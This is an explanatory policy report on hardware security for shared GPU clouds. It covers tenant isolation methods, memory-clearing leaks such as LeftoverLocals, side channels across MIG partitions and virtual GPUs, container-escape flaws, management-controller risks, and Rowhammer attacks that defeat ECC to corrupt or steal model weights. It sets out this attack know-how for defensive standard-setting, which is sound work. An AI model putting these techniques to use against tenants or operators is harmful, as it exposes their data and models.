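# Minimum hardware security standards for shared GPU computing

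## What is shared GPU infrastructure, and who has to trust whom?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Designers first built GPUs to draw images. Data centres now run thousands of them to train artificial intelligence (AI) models and to answer requests with the finished models (inference), because both tasks consist mainly of such calculations. Many organisations rent GPUs from an operator, the company that runs the data centre or rents out the hardware. These customers, called tenants, run their programs on machines that belong to someone else. Shared GPU infrastructure means the GPUs, servers and networks that several tenants use, at the same time or in turn.

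Operators share GPUs because a small job leaves most of a large one idle. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* (2025) gives the usual reasoning that several tenants on one card use it more fully and bring in more rent. Amazon's cloud business now rents out eighths of a GPU with 3 GB of memory each, according to AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon EC2 G6f instances with fractional GPUs* (2025), and TestingCatalog's *Google Cloud previews G4 VMs using NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a similar offer from Google in 2026. The tenants on such a card do not know each other and may be competitors. A minimum hardware security standard would set the protections that every operator must give them.

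### What a GPU holds

While a GPU trains a model, its memory holds batches of training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. During inference, it holds the weights, users' prompts, and a cache of intermediate results computed from those prompts. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that the processor often has to reload the weights and cache for each piece of output. GPUs therefore need very fast memory close to the processor. This is either high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the processor in the same package, or GDDR chips around it on the card.

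Encryption protects all of this on disk and on the network, but the processor needs it unencrypted. *Confidential Computing for AI*, from NVIDIA, the leading maker of these GPUs, describes the moment of decryption in memory as the weak point. Anyone who can read GPU memory at that moment can obtain a model that may have been expensive to train, or a stranger's medical history. Someone with write access can change the model's answers without altering the file on disk.

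### The ways of sharing

The simplest arrangement is to rent each whole server to one tenant at a time. Operators call this bare metal because none of their software runs between the tenant and the machine. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* ranks it as the best isolation on a single server, with no neighbours and much less access for the operator. It also costs the most, partly because the operator has to clean the machine between tenants, and NVIDIA thinks virtual machines are enough for most needs. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a review of clouds that specialise in GPUs ("neoclouds"), reports that the largest AI developers still take whole bare-metal clusters and generally allow the operator read-only access.

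Having containers take turns on a GPU is one of the least expensive ways to share it. A container is a packaged program that shares the host's operating system with its neighbours. By default, a GPU serves several programs by time-slicing, which means running a piece of work from each in rotation (*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*, 2026). An operator can therefore advertise one card as four. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* warns that these four have no memory or fault isolation from one another, while Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* says the same method provides isolation in software. The two descriptions are probably compatible. Each program has its own map of memory and cannot simply read a neighbour's data, but nothing limits how much memory it takes, and if the map fails, no hardware barrier keeps the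 programs apart.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service runs several programs at the same time on a shared cache and memory, so an error in one can affect the others. *Taming GPU Underutilization* describes the service as unsuitable for sharing between users for that reason, and Google Cloud recommends it mainly for processes that cooperate as one application.

A virtual GPU belongs to a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and GPU driver. The hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, divides the card among them. In NVIDIA's version, each virtual GPU gets a fixed block of memory for as long as it exists, though virtual GPUs may still take turns using the processing cores.

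Finally, some NVIDIA cards support Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), in which the hardware divides one card into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores, cache banks, memory controllers and address lines. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) lists the A100, H100, H200 and B200 among the models that support it. This separation does not extend beyond the card. Tenants who hold separate partitions in containers still share one driver on the host, according to *PAGE404* (2026), a study of attacks on such partitions.

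Operators also combine these methods, for instance by letting containers take turns inside a partition, and tenants cannot rely on a product's name to know which method it uses. AWS advertises eighths of an NVIDIA L4 as "GPU partitions", but the L4 is not on the list of cards that support MIG, so AWS must divide it some other way. A rule that required "partitioning" without defining it would allow very different products.

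### From the memory chip to the network

A tenant's program runs on a stack of components, and a fault low in the stack can defeat protections that work correctly higher up. The memory chips at the bottom hold the tenants' data and the page tables, which determine which program may use which part of memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts above them. A memory management unit on the GPU uses the page tables to translate and check a program's memory accesses. A small processor on the same card runs firmware, the low-level software built into a device, to start and configure the GPU. The driver, which has full privileges on the host computer, writes the page tables and handles every request from a tenant.

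The maps are stored in ordinary GPU memory, so corrupting that memory can change the access rules they set. Lin and colleagues did this on one card with error correction switched off and gained control of the whole host. They used Rowhammer, which flips bits by accessing neighbouring rows of memory cells very frequently.

The GPU sits in a server that has its own operating system or hypervisor and its own start-up firmware. The server also has a management controller (BMC), a small computer on the main board that lets administrators control the server remotely. Guo and Tomlinson note that the BMC works independently of the operating system and can change start-up settings and install firmware. Such firmware remains even after the operating system is reinstalled or the disk is replaced. A tenant who rents the whole server may still not control the BMC. Lambda, a GPU cloud, keeps control of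 it on its bare-metal machines so that it can monitor and repair them.

Fast network links connect GPUs within a rack and across racks, and many let one machine read another's memory directly. A separate management network connects to the controllers. If an operator leaves that network open, a tenant can bypass every layer just described.

### Four adversaries

A malicious tenant needs only an account and some money. Between April and July 2026, Nanos and colleagues tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. They found metadata about other tenants, broke out of containers and virtual machines on shared servers, and read data across tenant boundaries. At one provider, a chain of flaws let them run code in another tenant's environment, which they demonstrated between two accounts of their own. The exposed customer information came from banks, AI laboratories and, in one case, a national intelligence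 agency. The flaws were either already public or the result of provider misconfiguration, and the providers fixed what the testers reported. A hardware standard alone would not solve the problem, because better chips would not by themselves have secured an open management network or a badly configured storage server.

A dishonest or compromised operator starts with access to the lower layers. An administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account, can inspect the host's memory, replace the driver or install firmware. Guo and Tomlinson list theft, sabotage and carelessness by staff and contractors, and also count autonomous AI agents with access to the systems as insiders.

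Someone with physical access, such as a maintenance technician or a burglar, can open a server, replace a part or attach equipment to its wiring. Software defences do little against this, and confidential computing (running a workload in a hardware-protected area that the operator's own software cannot read) has to resist such an attacker at the chip package. Guo and Tomlinson leave the security of the building and its personnel to separate work at NIST.

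An attacker who tampers with the supply chain can hide a change in a server, GPU or network card before anyone else uses it. Guo and Tomlinson think the rush for AI hardware has made this chain concentrated and poorly secured. Renting can also make a customer part of the supply chain, because the same server later goes to someone else. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* cites the firm's 2019 finding that a tenant could alter a management controller's firmware, and that providers might not reinstall it before the next tenant arrived.

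### The three-way trust problem

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma", a phrase they borrow from NVIDIA. The users of an AI service want their data to stay private, the model's owner wants nobody to copy or sabotage its weights, and the operator fears that a customer's program will attack the data centre. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic similarly divides the parties into model owner, data owner and service provider.

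One company can hold two of these roles. An AI developer that serves its model from rented GPUs is both the model owner and the operator's tenant. Its customers, who may never have heard of the operator, are the data owners. NIST's draft uses "tenants" mainly for those customers, but the wider meaning used here includes the developer.

The remedies conflict because model owners and data owners want the operator to be unable to look inside a running workload, but an operator that cannot look inside has a harder time noticing that the workload is an attack. NVIDIA's answer, for which it sells the hardware, is confidential computing combined with attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the firmware and settings it started with. This addresses the operator's power over tenants. It does less for a data owner who worries that the model owner will misuse a prompt, because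 the model owner's software has to receive the prompt to use it.

### One GPU, one day, two tenants

Suppose an operator has one GPU server and two tenants, a firm that summarises medical letters and a game studio. In the morning, the medical firm rents the whole server for itself, loads its model and processes patients' letters. It returns the server at noon.

How the operator cleans the server determines what the studio could find on it. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes one procedure. The software restarts the server from a clean system and moves it off the tenant's network. It then erases the disks, checks that main-memory overwriting is switched on, clears the network configuration and verifies the inventory before offering the machine to anyone else. If the erasure of a solid-state disk fails, the server stays out of use. Other steps depend on the operator's policy. Attestation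 may be off, and reinstalling the firmware is an optional manual step. The list of reported results has no entry for GPU memory, so an operator would need separate evidence that it was cleared. Guo and Tomlinson single out this gap because a later tenant might read remnants of earlier work from uncleared memory.

In the afternoon the studio and the medical firm both return with small jobs, and the operator lets their containers take turns on the card. Either tenant's program can fill the card's memory and make the other's fail. If either tenant breaks out of its container, it reaches the host and, with it, the other's data. Hardware faults can also do harm without any attacker. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how clouds run language models, reports that a faulty compute unit can corrupt the work of several tenants with no error message, a failure known as silent data corruption. Separate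 partitions would remove the competition for memory, but the tenants would still share the driver.

The studio rents the whole server in the evening, and its unreleased artwork is at risk from anything the medical firm might have left in the firmware that morning. The next day, the medical firm faces the same risk from the studio. When tenants take turns on a server, each has to trust every earlier tenant not to have tampered with it and every later tenant not to recover data left on it.

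### What a minimum standard is

In this report, a minimum standard is a set of requirements that a public authority makes binding on every operator within its scope. It includes a way to check whether operators comply and a consequence for those that don't. The controls in the standard are its baseline, which operators may exceed.

Guidance is not binding in itself, and NIST's draft states that organisations outside government may use it voluntarily. But other rules can make guidance mandatory. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that US procurement rules already require federal contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Companies that do no federal business are not subject to that requirement.

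Certification, in which an independent auditor confirms that a company meets published criteria, is usually voluntary. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* reports that some GPU clouds in a 2025 rating were operating without even SOC 2 or ISO 27001, two common audits of how a firm manages security.

Contract terms bind only the parties who sign, and they reflect those parties' bargaining power. An AI laboratory that rents thousands of servers can insist on bare metal and restricted access, while someone who rents an eighth of a GPU by the hour accepts the operator's terms. This is the main economic argument for a legal minimum standard. *LLMs in Cloud* describes a trade-off between packing tenants densely and isolating them provably. The operator profits from density, but much of the loss from a breach falls on others. However, requiring stronger isolation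 can raise the price of the smallest and cheapest slices for the customers who depend on them.

### Who could be bound

Only the chip maker can build partitions into a GPU, add a root of trust (the protected component where all other checks of a device start) or sign the GPU's firmware. Requiring operators to use these features would therefore in effect require them to buy certain models, and older cards would drop out of the shared market. The server maker supplies the main board, management controller and start-up firmware, and must release fixes when someone finds a flaw in them.

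The operator decides how much of this takes effect. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out GPUs with error correction off by default, although the cards support it. The operator also chooses how the GPUs are shared, cleans the machines between tenants and configures the networks, where Nanos and colleagues found many of the failures. Security obligations that left out the operator would miss most of the known incidents, but making the operator solely responsible would require it to vouch for silicon and firmware it cannot inspect.

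The operator may be more than one company. Blocks and Files mentions GPU clouds that resell other providers' hardware, some of them without a SOC 2 audit. The company that bills the tenant may then have no access to the management controller, so a standard has to specify which company is responsible for it.

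## How are tenants on the same hardware kept apart?

Isolation has to stop a tenant from reading data an earlier tenant left behind. It also has to stop tenants who use the hardware at the same time from reading one another's data and from disturbing or observing one another's workloads. Operators have several measures for this, but none covers everything, and researchers have found gaps in each.

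### Clearing memory between tenants

GPUs do not clear their memory when they pass from one user to the next, according to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (2024), which describes how the supercomputing centre at MIT Lincoln Laboratory separates its users. A GPU cannot detect that the next job belongs to someone else, so the earlier user's data stays in its memory and in its registers, which hold values during a calculation. The centre therefore runs the manufacturer's clearing steps from a script after every job.

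Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, recovered another user's conversation with a language model from data left in local memory, a small, fast area that GPU programs use as scratch space. The attacker only had to run ordinary programs on the same card, and could do so from a different container. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a longer account from the security firm where both worked, reports a leak of about 5.5 MB each time a program ran on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, or about 181 MB for each question to the model. Nothing logged the reads. The conditions favoured the attacker, since the model was openly available and the researchers had replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more typical version.

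The researchers tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak on GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. Google confirmed it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm reported that their devices were not affected, which limits the effect on data centres, where NVIDIA's cards dominate. AMD's data-centre cards were affected, however. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* dates the fix to May 2024 for the MI300X and June 2025 for virtual machines on the MI210, almost 17 months after the disclosure.

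AMD's fix for the leak is a new operating mode that clears registers between processes and prevents processes from running in parallel. The mode is off by default, so installing every update does not close the leak unless an administrator also turns the mode on. AMD expects it to slow down cards that would otherwise run several processes at once, and the slowdown depends on how many processes would have run in parallel.

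Similar flaws have appeared since. AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* lists driver and Linux fixes from 2025 for another leak between processes. MITRE's *CVE-2026-0427* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes firmware that did not properly clean up registers shared between virtual machines. The flaw affects AMD's MI210, MI300X, MI325X and V710. Version 8.2.0.K of AMD's host software fixes it on the first three, and V710 owners have to contact AMD.

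The standard should require the operator to clear a GPU's main memory, local memory, caches and registers before the GPU passes to a new tenant, so that a test tenant cannot recover a known pattern written by the previous one. A rule that mentioned only "GPU memory" might miss the places where most of these leaks occurred. For a card that one tenant rents at a time, the only overhead is the time that clearing takes. If tenants take turns many times a second, the operator has to clear the smaller stores at every switch and, on AMD's cards, also give up parallel use.

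### Partitioning a card

Clearing memory does not protect a tenant from a neighbour who is active at the same time. Hardware partitions (MIG) prevent that neighbour from filling another tenant's memory and confine many faults to the partition where they occur. *GPU-Virt-Bench* treats MIG as the practical upper limit of isolation in NVIDIA's current products.

*An Online Fragmentation-Aware GPU Scheduler for Multi-Tenant MIG-based Clouds* goes further and says that hardware isolation protects tenants from side-channel attacks, but recent experiments contradict this. In such an attack, the attacker learns about someone's work from measurable side effects, such as small delays, without reading the data.

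Gu, Levine and colleagues tested NVIDIA's H100 and H200 in *Behind Bars* (2026). A program in one partition could not push data out of a neighbour's share of the cache. But some activity in one partition slightly slowed certain operations in the others, and a tenant could use those delays to tell when a neighbour's program launched new pieces of work. With a small language model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the researchers could use this to determine an answer's exact length in 97.4% of cases, measured in tokens (units of text averaging about three quarters of an English word). They could also tell which of several models the neighbour was running.

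The attack did not recover any text, and it works well only if the neighbour's model handles one request at a time. Gu and colleagues say this is common in the lightly used services that rent small partitions. Other tenants on the card made the signal noisier but did not remove it. The attack on applications failed on the older A100 and A30. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in June 2025. The company gave them no details of a fix for the H100 generation but said its newer Blackwell cards isolate partitions more strongly.

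*PAGE404* reports another leak on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a processor and a GPU in one module. All partitions share the driver and the hardware that counts memory accesses. A tenant in one partition could identify a neighbour's language model with roughly 90% accuracy and estimate how many tokens it had processed to within about five on average. The leak also revealed something about ordinary programs when the neighbour was not using the GPU. A classifier trained on one cloud provider's machine picked the right model out of 20 in 72% of attempts on another provider's machine.

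NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and tenants who distrust each other do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers answer that their attack does not need a shared link. The leaked information is coarse, but whether it is harmless depends on the tenant. The medical firm in the earlier example loses little if a stranger learns that its summaries are 80 tokens long, but an AI developer may not want competitors to know which model it is testing.

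The same flaws can also create covert channels, which let two cooperating programs pass data to each other without permission. The GH200 channel carried about 8,500 bits a second, or roughly 4 MB an hour. At that rate, malicious code inside a tenant's otherwise sealed environment could leak a password or an encryption key almost at once, but leaking a 100 GB model would take about three years.

Partitions also depend on software that can fail. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could corrupt data or hang the system when an operator changed the partitions. It affected the 535 and 580 driver series, and NVIDIA fixed it in versions 535.309.01 and 580.159.03.

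The main drawback of partitioning is inflexibility. Partitions come in fixed sizes, and the operator has to stop the work on a card to change them. As jobs start and finish, a card can end up with enough free capacity for the next job, but split into pieces that are each too small for it. On cards such as the A100 and H100, partitions cannot run graphics programs, so they are unsuitable for virtual desktops.

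A standard for resource sharing could require that, when tenants share a card at the same time, one tenant's use of all the cores and memory it can get does not make another tenant's program fail or slow it by more than a stated percentage. An inspector can test this with two accounts. Side channels are harder because nobody can test for undiscovered leaks. It would be more realistic to require operators to state, before renting out part of a card, which sharing method they use and which published leaks still affect that card.

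### The gatekeeper between the GPU and the host

A GPU can read and write the host computer's main memory without going through the processor. The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) checks these accesses against tables that the host controls. Without it, a tenant who gained control of a GPU could reach the memory of the operating system and of every other tenant on the server. When an operator assigns a whole GPU to a virtual machine, the IOMMU confines the card to that machine's memory.

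The IOMMU limits which parts of host memory a GPU may write to, but does not check what the GPU writes there. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that two earlier Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory, GDDRHammer and GeForge, took over the host only with the IOMMU switched off, whereas *GPUBreach* (Lin and colleagues) succeeded with it on. In *GPUBreach*, the GPU stayed within its permitted area and corrupted data there that the host's driver trusted.

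The checks take time, so newer systems let a GPU store address translations it has already received and skip the lookup next time. This recovers much of the speed, but it makes the host's protection depend partly on the GPU's hardware working correctly.

On every shared server, a GPU's attempt to read or write host memory outside its assigned area must fail and be recorded in the operator's log. This costs little compared with partitioning because no part of the card has to sit idle. Operators have little reason to leave the IOMMU off on a shared server, and a regulator could require it without pricing anyone out of the market.

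### Containers and virtual machines

Tenants in containers share an operating system and driver, and they also depend on highly privileged host software that makes the GPU available inside the container. NVIDIA's version is the Container Toolkit. In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in versions up to 1.16.1 that could let a malicious container image access the host's files. The fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another in February 2025 with version 1.17.4. In July 2025, it fixed CVE-2025-23266 in version 1.17.8. That flaw could let a container run its own code on the host with elevated privileges.

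These attacks require the ability to start a container of the attacker's choosing, which many GPU clouds sell. Fixes help only if operators install them, and some of the flaws that Nanos and colleagues used against GPU clouds were already public.

A tenant who takes over a virtual machine's operating system and driver still needs a second flaw to escape the virtual machine. AMD (2026) disclosed one such flaw in May. Its GPUs did not properly separate the controls of the circuits that process JPEG images, so one virtual machine could potentially read and change another's data. AMD rated the flaw's severity 8.8 out of 10.

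Virtual machines that share a card also leak information through timing. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, examined NVIDIA's virtual GPUs, which take turns on the processing cores. A tenant could identify, with up to 91% accuracy, the websites a neighbour opened on a virtual desktop, and could detect hidden opponents in the video game Counter-Strike 2. The attacker had to share the card but needed no special rights. Jin and colleagues name Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud and Vultr as companies that rent out such shares.

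NVIDIA concluded in March 2025 that this side channel was not a bug, and said that newer designs would separate the affected component better. That position is harder to defend when the leak reveals someone's browsing history, which is private in itself, than when it reveals the length of a chatbot's answer. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used another side channel to show that programs taking turns on a GPU without any virtual machine are also exposed.

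Operators can combine the two approaches by giving each virtual machine its own hardware partition. NVIDIA's *MIG-Backed vGPU* says this arrangement provides exclusive resources and truly parallel work. It should remove the leaks that come from taking turns on the same cores, and it gives each tenant a separate driver. However, *PAGE404* cites a recent attack, MIGraine, that leaked information across partitions even when each belonged to a separate virtual GPU. NVIDIA also does not offer virtual GPUs on Arm-based systems such as the GH200, so the strongest isolation available when sharing one of those is a hardware partition inside a container.

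When virtual machines take turns on a GPU, only one runs at a time, so any capacity it doesn't use is wasted. By default, NVIDIA's scheduler lets them compete for time, and a busy virtual machine can slow the others down. An operator can instead guarantee each one a fixed share of time, but then the others can't use whatever time it leaves idle.

The rule could require tenants who do not know each other to run in separate virtual machines, each with its own GPU driver, and require the host to be patched against published escape flaws within a set number of days of each fix's release. An inspector could check this from version numbers. The rule would end the cheapest form of sharing, in which strangers' containers take turns on one card, and would rule out shared GH200s until NVIDIA supports virtual GPUs on them.

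### One tenant per card

Renting a whole card to one tenant at a time removes every leak that depends on two tenants being active on the same GPU, but the tenant may still share the server with others. Cards in a server often exchange data over direct links, and *NVBleed* (2025) demonstrated the first side-channel attack on this traffic. *PAGE404* points out that the attack depends on saturating the link, which gets harder as links get faster. If the operator gives out cards through containers, the tenants also share a host, and the flaws in the Container Toolkit apply in full.

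The cost of limiting each card to one tenant depends almost entirely on the size of the job. *Flex-MIG* (2025) leaves large language models and long training runs out of its study of partitioning because they already fill at least one GPU. The rule would cost customers running these jobs very little. But seven tenants who each need a seventh of a card would occupy seven cards instead of one.

A standard could require that while a tenant holds a card, no other tenant's program may run on it or use a direct link to it. The operator's scheduling records would show whether it complied. Because exclusive use costs more, a regulator might require it only for sensitive data or valuable models, and let other customers choose a cheaper share of a card once they know what sharing leaks.

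### One tenant per server

A server with a single tenant has no neighbour who could attack through the driver, the hypervisor or the links between cards. But a tenant with full control of a machine can reach parts that a virtual machine would hide. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attacks on a server's start-up firmware become feasible when someone rents the bare machine or takes over its management controller (BMC). Firmware changes persist after the tenant leaves, so they put the next customer at risk.

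For controllers, Guo and Tomlinson list leaked credentials, full remote access through insecure interfaces and attacks that move from the controller to the host. A 2025 case combined several of these dangers. In March, AMI, which supplies controller software to many server makers, released a fix for CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that let an attacker who could reach a controller bypass its login and take control of the server. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were known to be using.

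Before AMI's fix could protect a data centre, each server maker had to build it into its own firmware, and the operator then had to install that firmware on every machine, which usually required some downtime. If only operators had a deadline, some would be penalized for a manufacturer's delay, so manufacturers need a deadline too.

A separate management network protects operators while they wait, but a tenant with a whole server may be able to reach its management controller from inside the machine. A requirement therefore has to prohibit connections to management controllers both from a tenant's network and from any operating system the tenant controls. An inspector can test this by renting a server and trying to connect by both routes.

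Before each new tenant, the operator must also check all firmware on the server against the manufacturer's approved versions and reinstall any that does not match. Neither rule slows the tenant's work, but the server sits empty between customers while the operator carries them out. That hardly matters for a lease of several months but could make hourly rentals uneconomic.

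## Is error-correcting memory enough to protect shared GPUs?

The barriers between tenants only work if memory keeps its contents, because one wrong bit in a page table can give a program access to another tenant's memory. Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits that let the hardware detect wrong bits and repair some of them. In July 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on ECC as a defence against Rowhammer. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published an attack that took control of a computer through an NVIDIA card with ECC turned on.

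### How error correction works

GPU memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every cell regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6. A cell that loses or gains too much charge between refreshes returns the wrong value.

ECC hardware computes a few check bits from the data whenever it writes to memory, and checks them against the data when it reads. The codes on current GDDR6 cards can correct one wrong bit in each protected block and detect two, which is called SECDED (single-error correction, double-error detection).

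The 8-bit extended Hamming code does the same on a scale small enough to follow by hand. It protects four bits of data with four check bits. Number the eight bits from 1 to 8 and put the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Bits 1, 2 and 4 are check bits, and the hardware sets each of them so that its group contains an even number of ones:

- group 1 consists of bits 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2 consists of bits 2, 3, 6 and 7
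- group 4 consists of bits 4, 5, 6 and 7

Bit 8 then makes the number of ones in the whole word even. To store the data 1011, the hardware writes 0110 0110.

| Bits that flip | Word in memory | Groups with an odd number of ones | Ones in the whole word | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0110 0110 | none | even | returns 1011 |
| 5 | 0110 1110 | 1 and 4 | odd | repairs bit 5, returns 1011 |
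| 5 and 6 | 0110 1010 | 1 and 2 | even | reports an error it cannot repair |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 0110 1000 | 4 | odd | "repairs" bit 4, returns 1100 |

When only bit 5 flips, groups 1 and 4 come out odd, so the hardware repairs bit 1 + 4 = 5. When bits 5 and 6 both flip, groups 1 and 2 come out odd, which would point to bit 3. But the whole word still has an even number of ones, so it can't contain exactly one flip. Flips in bits 1 and 2, 4 and 7, or 3 and 8 would give the same readings, so the hardware can't tell which two bits are wrong and reports an uncorrectable error.

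Three flips make the whole word odd again, just as a single flip would, and only group 4 is odd. The hardware therefore changes bit 4, which was correct. The new word passes every check, so the program receives 1100 instead of 1011, and the error log records this silent data corruption as a successful correction.

Real codes protect longer blocks. NVIDIA does not publish the code on its GDDR6 cards, but Lin and colleagues inferred, while developing the GPUThor attack, that one byte of check bits protects each 16 bytes of data. As in the small example, when three bits flipped in one block, the card flipped a fourth, whose position depended on the other three, and logged a corrected error.

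An error-correcting code that protects memory in 16-byte blocks works well against scattered accidental faults, since two of them rarely hit the same block. An attacker who can cause thousands of bit flips is much more likely to get two or three into one block.

### What it costs and who has it switched on

On GDDR6 cards, the check bits take up memory that programs could otherwise use, and fetching them takes time. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured both effects on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that clouds also rent out. ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and reduced memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can move data to and from memory, by up to 12%. It also took up about 6% of the memory, because every 32 bytes of data need two check bytes.

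The A6000 has 48 GB of memory. ECC takes about 3 GB, which could hold about 1.5 billion weights at the two bytes per weight many models use, and leaves about 45 GB. An operator that splits the card into eight equal shares would rent out about 5.6 GB per share instead of 6 GB. A job that takes 10 hours without ECC would take between 10 hours 18 minutes and 11 hours with it. Lin and colleagues called these losses of memory and speed reasonable, but an operator competing on price may disagree.

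Newer memory chips have error correction inside the chip, called on-die ECC. Lin and colleagues list the A100 (HBM2e memory), the H100 and B100 (HBM3 or its successor, HBM3e), and the consumer RTX 5090 (GDDR7) as GPUs with on-die ECC. Users cannot switch it off in HBM3 and GDDR7, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. GDDR6 workstation cards such as the A6000 instead rely on system-level ECC, which runs in the GPU's memory controller. It is optional, and most systems leave it off because of its overhead.

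Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers renting out A6000s and A4000s with ECC off by default. For GPUThor, the same laboratory rented an A4000, an A4500 and an A5000 from a cloud provider that did not let customers switch ECC on. By contrast, the GPUHammer study reports that AWS and Google Cloud let a customer's virtual machine switch ECC off. A tenant with a card to itself may have good reason to do that, but if the card is passed on with ECC still off, the next tenant loses that protection without knowing it.

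### The attacks on cards without ECC

Memory chips arrange their cells in rows, and opening one row slightly disturbs the charge in nearby rows. If a program opens a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit nearby can flip. As manufacturers have packed cells more densely, the number of openings needed has fallen. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues cite about 139,000 openings for DDR3, an older generation of ordinary computer memory, and about 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. They measured typical values of around 11,000 on GDDR6 cards.

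Memory makers built a defence into their chips years ago. It gives an early refresh to the neighbours of rows that programs open unusually often, but it can track only a limited number of rows at once. Researchers had already defeated it on ordinary computer memory, and GPUHammer showed that they could also defeat it on a discrete graphics card.

Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks (independent sections of a memory chip) on each of three NVIDIA cards, all without system-level ECC. They flipped eight bits on the A6000, enough to ruin a model, and none on an A100 or a laptop RTX 3080. In a common 16-bit format, a model weight has an exponent, like a number in scientific notation, and flipping the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. The researchers damaged five image-recognition models this way. In the worst case, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used one,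 fell from 80% to 0.02%.

Of the four bit flips tested on the models, the two that hit the top bit of the exponent had a large effect, and the two that changed lower bits had almost none. The attack also required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU, and the victim's software to reuse freed memory predictably.

NVIDIA responded with a security notice in July 2025. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes NVIDIA as saying the researchers had shown that system-level ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, NVIDIA advised customers to check that ECC was on across seven product families, from the older Volta cards to the recent Blackwell ones. AMD responded in December, although no bit flips had been reported on its GPUs. AMD's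 *GPUHammer* (2025) says that ECC on its GDDR6 products will help because the hardware will either correct the corruption or report it.

Both companies claimed more than the evidence justified. All eight flips were single flips, which a SECDED code corrects, and Lin and colleagues had explicitly left attacks on cards with ECC to future work. The study supported only the narrower claim that ECC would stop this particular attack. In 2025 nobody knew how many flips a stronger attack could produce, so it was unclear whether ECC would stop one.

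Three more attacks followed in 2026. Hu and colleagues tested GDDRHammer on 25 cards, the largest sample so far, and caused bit flips on 16 of 17 A6000s but on none of the eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, which are from the next generation. The vulnerable A6000s varied widely. Six hours of testing produced 233 flips per GB on one card and 4,051 on another, with an average of 1,032, so a regulator could not declare a model safe after testing one card. With both ECC and the IOMMU (which controls the GPU's access to the host's memory) off, an ordinary user's program could read and change all of the host's memory. This took an average of 63 seconds in 100 trials on a card whose weak spots the researchers had already mapped.

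GeForge, an attack from another team, produced 1,171 bit flips on a consumer RTX 3060 and 202 on an A6000, according to Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system*. It also gained access to all of the host's memory.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the third attack, GPUBreach, on an A6000 with ECC off. They took over the host, read secret keys that one of NVIDIA's cryptography libraries held in GPU memory, and copied the weights of a language model. They also changed a single branch in the code of a shared mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of models that used it from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the models' weights for tampering would not have detected this change. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice.

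### GPUThor and the cards with ECC on

The four earlier attacks produced too few flips to threaten ECC. Lin and colleagues found a way to disturb GDDR6 much more intensely. They tested it on four NVIDIA workstation cards of the Ampere generation, attacking four memory banks on each card for 24 hours per bank. With ECC off, they counted from about 72,000 flips per GB on the A4000 to 377,000 on the A5000. The A5000's rate is close to the highest that researchers have reached on ordinary computer memory, about 550,000.

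The four cards had 188,584 distinct flips in total. Two flips fell within the same 16 bytes in 387 places, or roughly one pair for every 490 flips, and three did in two places. At this ratio, an attack that yields eight flips will almost never defeat a SECDED code, while one that yields tens of thousands per bank probably will. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the pairs and both triples.

The table compares the attacks on the one card they all used. The flip rates are those Lin and colleagues compiled for GPUThor, all measured with ECC off.

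| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | ECC during the attack | IOMMU during the attack | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | off | not relevant | ruined a neighbour's model |
| GeForge | 18 | off | off | read and changed all host memory |
| GPUBreach | 45 | off | on | full control of the host |
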